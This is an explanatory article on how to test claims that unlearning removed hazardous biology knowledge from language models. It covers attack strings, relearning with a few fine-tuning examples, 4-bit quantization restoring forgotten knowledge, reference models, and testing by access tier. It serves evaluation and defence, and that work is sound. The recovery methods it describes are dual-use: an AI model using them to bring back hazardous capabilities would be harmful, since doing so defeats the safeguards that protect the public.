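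Prompts can carry information too. The same paper calculates that a 100-token attack string can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions. In an experiment, such a string raised an ordinary Llama 3.2 1B model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, but the researchers had tuned it on a copy of the model that had memorised the test. Attackers typically tune a string on fewer than ten questions, so improvement on the other questions more likely comes from knowledge still in the model.

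An attack is evidence of a hidden skill only if it recovers more of that skill than it produces in a filtered reference model, and only the difference counts. It also helps to start with as little training data as possible. In earlier work that the paper cites, fine-tuning on five unrelated examples raised an RMU model's score on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost the original 64.4%. Five unrelated examples can't teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

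Few developers will have a filtered reference model of the right size. The substitutes, roughly from best to worst, are a pair of smaller models trained with and without the material, a checkpoint from before the material entered training, and another developer's model that has similar general ability but lacks the skill. Yoon and colleagues ask anyone who uses a substitute to state where it came from, what it approximates and what it doesn't. If no substitute is available, a developer can still measure how capable the model becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

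### Compression can undo the change

Companies often quantize a model before release, rounding its weights to save memory. For a block of weights w and N bits, a common formula is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.07 and unlearning moved another weight from 0.021 to 0.023. With 4 bits, the step Δ is 0.01 and both values round to 0.02, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.00055 and they round to different values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that changes smaller than half a step will often vanish. If that happens to enough weights, the compressed model is practically the same as the model before unlearning.

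Compressing an unlearned model to 4 bits can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning removed. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Llama 2 7B forget a set of news articles. On average, the unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles before compression and about 54% after it. In one case, where the unlearning method was gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other predictions, compression raised the score for the forgotten articles from 27 to 51. The score for articles the model should have remembered also rose, from 23 to 46, so compression also undid collateral damage from the unlearning.

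Not every method has this weakness. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its removal of hazardous knowledge held after 8-bit and 4-bit compression. Developers can't infer one method's result from another's, but testing each method takes little compute because compressing a model requires no further training.

The same goes for any other change made after the tests, such as fine-tuning the model into an assistant. Developers should test the exact version they will release. If they release the weights openly, they should also test the compressed versions other people are likely to make.

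### Why finding nothing proves little

A claim of removal is refuted if testers recover the capability even once and verify the result. Repeated failures to recover it can't prove the claim, because the testers may have asked too few questions, used the wrong prompts or stopped the fine-tuning too early. They can reduce the last risk by first checking, as Deeb and Roger did, that the attack recovers something they have hidden on purpose.

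A model can also score like a reference model while differing from it internally. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, 170 unlearned models stayed useful. Of these, 132 moved closer to the scores of a model trained without the forget set, but 159 moved further from that model in their internal activations. This suggests that matching a reference model's scores is much easier than matching its internal activations. The increased distance doesn't show that the knowledge survived, since a large change of any kind would increase it. Khan and colleagues warn against presenting any combined score as proof of erasure.

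A developer can honestly report which attacks testers tried, how much time, data and computing power they used, and that none of the attacks brought the skill back above the limit. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) cautions against generalising even this result beyond the questions the testers asked.

### What each form of access requires

The amount of testing should depend on what people will be able to do with the model:

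| Access | What users can do | What the developer has to show | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Send prompts and read replies | No realistic prompt brings the skill out | Held-out tests of each sub-skill in several formats and in long conversations; attacks by skilled outsiders on the whole system, including its filters; fine-tuning attacks, as a warning of what untried prompts might recover |
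| Hosted model that customers can fine-tune | Also train the model on their own data | The skill stays below the limit after any training the service allows | All of the above; relearning tests through the customers' own interface, up to its limits, with both hazardous and harmless data |
| Open weights | Alter, compress or retrain the model, and delete any filter | The skill is gone from the weights, or the model stays below the danger level even after determined retraining | Tests of each sub-skill without filters; long relearning tests with several settings and a reference model; tests after compression; malicious fine-tuning by a well-equipped team |

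A hosted model can be safe enough even if a skill is still there but hidden, but the developer shouldn't describe the skill as removed. If theft of the weights is a serious possibility, the last row applies to hosted models too.

Customer fine-tuning is in one respect easier to test than open weights, because the service limits how much training a customer can do. Testers can train the model up to that limit, though they can't try every dataset a customer might upload.

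When the weights are open, there is no maximum on what attackers can try, so a score just under the limit isn't enough. The developer needs a margin for attacks that don't exist yet, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

### Is this worth the cost?

Such testing is expensive and can never be complete. At WMDP's rate of about $55 per question, writing 1,000 new questions for each of four sub-skills would cost around $220,000. Training a reference model on filtered data would cost far more. Lizzo and Heck call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. A small developer could reasonably ask why it should pay for tests that can't settle whether the capability is gone.

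Cheap tests catch many failed removals. Once the questions are written, it costs almost nothing to reorder the answers, ask the model to reconsider or compress the weights. Short fine-tuning runs are also cheap, and they revealed failures in most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. Most removal claims would probably fail before anyone had to pay for a reference model. Developers could also share the cost of writing questions, provided they keep the questions out of public training data.

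A developer can always make a smaller claim, such as "The model fails these 4,000 questions when asked directly." That claim needs only the early steps of testing, and it may be all that a company with good filters has to show. But it doesn't justify releasing open weights. A developer who can't run the relearning tests should assume that the skill is still there and decide whether the model would be safe to release with it.
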